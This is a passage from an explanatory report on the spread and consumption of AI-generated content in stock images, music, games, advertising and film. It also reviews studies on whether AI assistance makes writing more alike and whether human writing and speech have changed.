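Stock images are different, because customers buy the machine-made ones in large numbers. Adobe Stock accepts AI images if contributors label them, and by spring 2025 nearly half of its pictures had that label. On the marketplace that Goldberg and his co-author studied, AI images made up about 60% of sales in the sections that allowed them. A company that needs a picture of a handshake for a brochure may not care whether the people in it are real. The sales figure doesn't show how many people saw each picture, since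 one buyer may put it on a billboard and another in an internal presentation.

### Music

Deezer, a French streaming service, checks every new track it receives with a detector for AI-generated music, which provides the clearest comparison between the music people make and the music they hear.

| | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of new tracks |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% |
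| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |

In November 2025 these tracks got about 0.5% of streams. Deezer judged up to 70% of those plays to be fraudulent, mostly from software that plays a track repeatedly to collect royalties. If the figure was 70%, real listeners' plays of these tracks made up about 0.15% of all streams.

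But the gap exaggerates listeners' indifference to AI music. New tracks compete with a catalogue of more than 100 million older ones, and most new music by humans also gets very few plays. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with human tracks released in the same week. Deezer also keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, which is one reason few people hear them. Songs that a musician wrote with some help from AI don't count as fully AI-generated, so the share of songs made with any AI is probably higher.

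Some AI music has found an audience. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose music and pictures were AI-generated, had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in July 2025. That November, "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, topped *Billboard*'s chart of country song downloads. Few people still buy downloads, so a few thousand sales are enough to lead that chart.

### Games, advertising and film

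Since January 2024, Valve, which runs the Steam games store, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI. Ichiro Lambe, of the firm Totally Human Media, counted 7,818 games with such a notice in July 2025, about 7% of the store's catalogue. About one in five games released that year had one. The count includes games with a single generated poster as well as games made almost entirely with AI, and it depends on developers being honest. In January 2026 Valve clarified that the rule covers what players see and hear, not tools that only help developers work faster, so later counts may not be comparable.

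Most games on Steam sell few copies, so the one in five titles with AI notices may not account for a fifth of playing time. Some of them are very popular, though. Activision disclosed that it had used generative AI for some of the artwork in *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6*, so millions of people may have seen a little AI art without choosing a game for its use of AI.

Advertisers pay for their audience, so an AI ad can reach millions of people whether or not they like it, as Coca-Cola's Christmas commercials did in 2024 and 2025. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an American trade group, reported in 2025 that advertisers expected generative AI to create or enhance about 40% of digital video ads by 2026. The forecast came from people with an interest in appearing up to date, and "enhance" can mean as little as changing the background for a different city.

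Evidence about film comes mostly from individual productions. Netflix said in July 2025 that its Argentine series *El Eternauta* included an AI-generated shot of a building collapsing, completed ten times faster than it would have been with ordinary visual effects. In *The Brutalist*, a 2024 drama, AI improved the actors' Hungarian pronunciation. Both productions had large audiences and contained very little AI material.

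### Does AI-assisted work become more alike?

If millions of people ask the same few models for help, their work may start to look the same. Doshi and Hauser found this with short stories, and Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found a similar pattern when they asked 36 people to come up with ideas. Each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with another creativity tool, but different people's ideas were more alike, which a writer who sees only her own draft wouldn't notice.

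The way developers train a model may affect how similar its users' writing becomes. Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write essays with GPT-3, with InstructGPT or with no help. Essays written with InstructGPT were more similar to each other than those written without help, but essays written with GPT-3 were not. InstructGPT was trained on human preferences, which teaches a model to favour answers that most people like and probably leaves writers fewer unusual suggestions to accept.

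Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. AI suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans', and some descriptions of Indian customs began to read as though an outsider had written them.

In news, AI rewriting may make coverage more varied but less informative. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) describes simulations in which language models rewrote journalists' articles. Each rewritten article stayed close to its source but was less similar to other human articles on the same topic than those articles were to one another, so adding AI versions to a collection could make its wording more varied. When given the same news agency report as journalists, the models left out more than twice as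 many names of people, places and organisations.

Another concern is that future models will learn from the output of earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each mainly on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and eventually the output became nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) avoided this by adding each generation's output to the original human data instead of replacing it. The web is closer to the second experiment, since archives still hold old human-written pages. But if AI pages become the majority, developers will have to work harder to find new human writing.

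### Have people changed how they write and speak?

On average, writing on the web has become more like that of language models. In Pew's sample of pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes appeared 11.2 times per 10,000 words in the first half of 2026, about twice as often as in the first half of 2023. The frequency of a set of words typical of language models, such as "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", also more than doubled.

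That comparison depends heavily on its starting point. The first sample could contain only pages published in the few months after ChatGPT's release. About two thirds of the increase in favoured words came by the second half of 2023, and from then until the first half of 2026 they became only about 21% more common. Em dashes, by contrast, became slightly rarer before rising sharply in 2025 and 2026. Newer models may simply write differently from older ones. These counts mix human and machine-made pages, so they can't show that people's own writing has changed.

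Cunningham and colleagues studied nearly 17 million scientific papers published between 2000 and 2024. For more than two decades, papers had been using more words that exaggerate their importance and becoming harder to read. AI did not start either trend, but both accelerated after 2023, when words typical of AI also became more common, especially in computer science and engineering. AI may have made researchers' prose more boastful, or researchers under pressure to stand out may have used AI to exaggerate as they already did.

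Speech is better evidence, because most people don't consult a chatbot as they talk. Yakura and colleagues (2025) examined transcripts of about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used words typical of its output, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often than expected from earlier trends. Some speakers may have been reading from AI-written scripts. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) reduced that problem by using unscripted conversations from podcasts about science and technology, and still found a moderate rise in words associated with AI. People in those fields use chatbots more than most, so the general public's speech may have changed less.

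People can also avoid a model's typical wording once they notice it. Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve" became less common in research abstracts soon after academics began to joke about it in early 2024, while less conspicuous words typical of model output, such as "significant", continued to spread.
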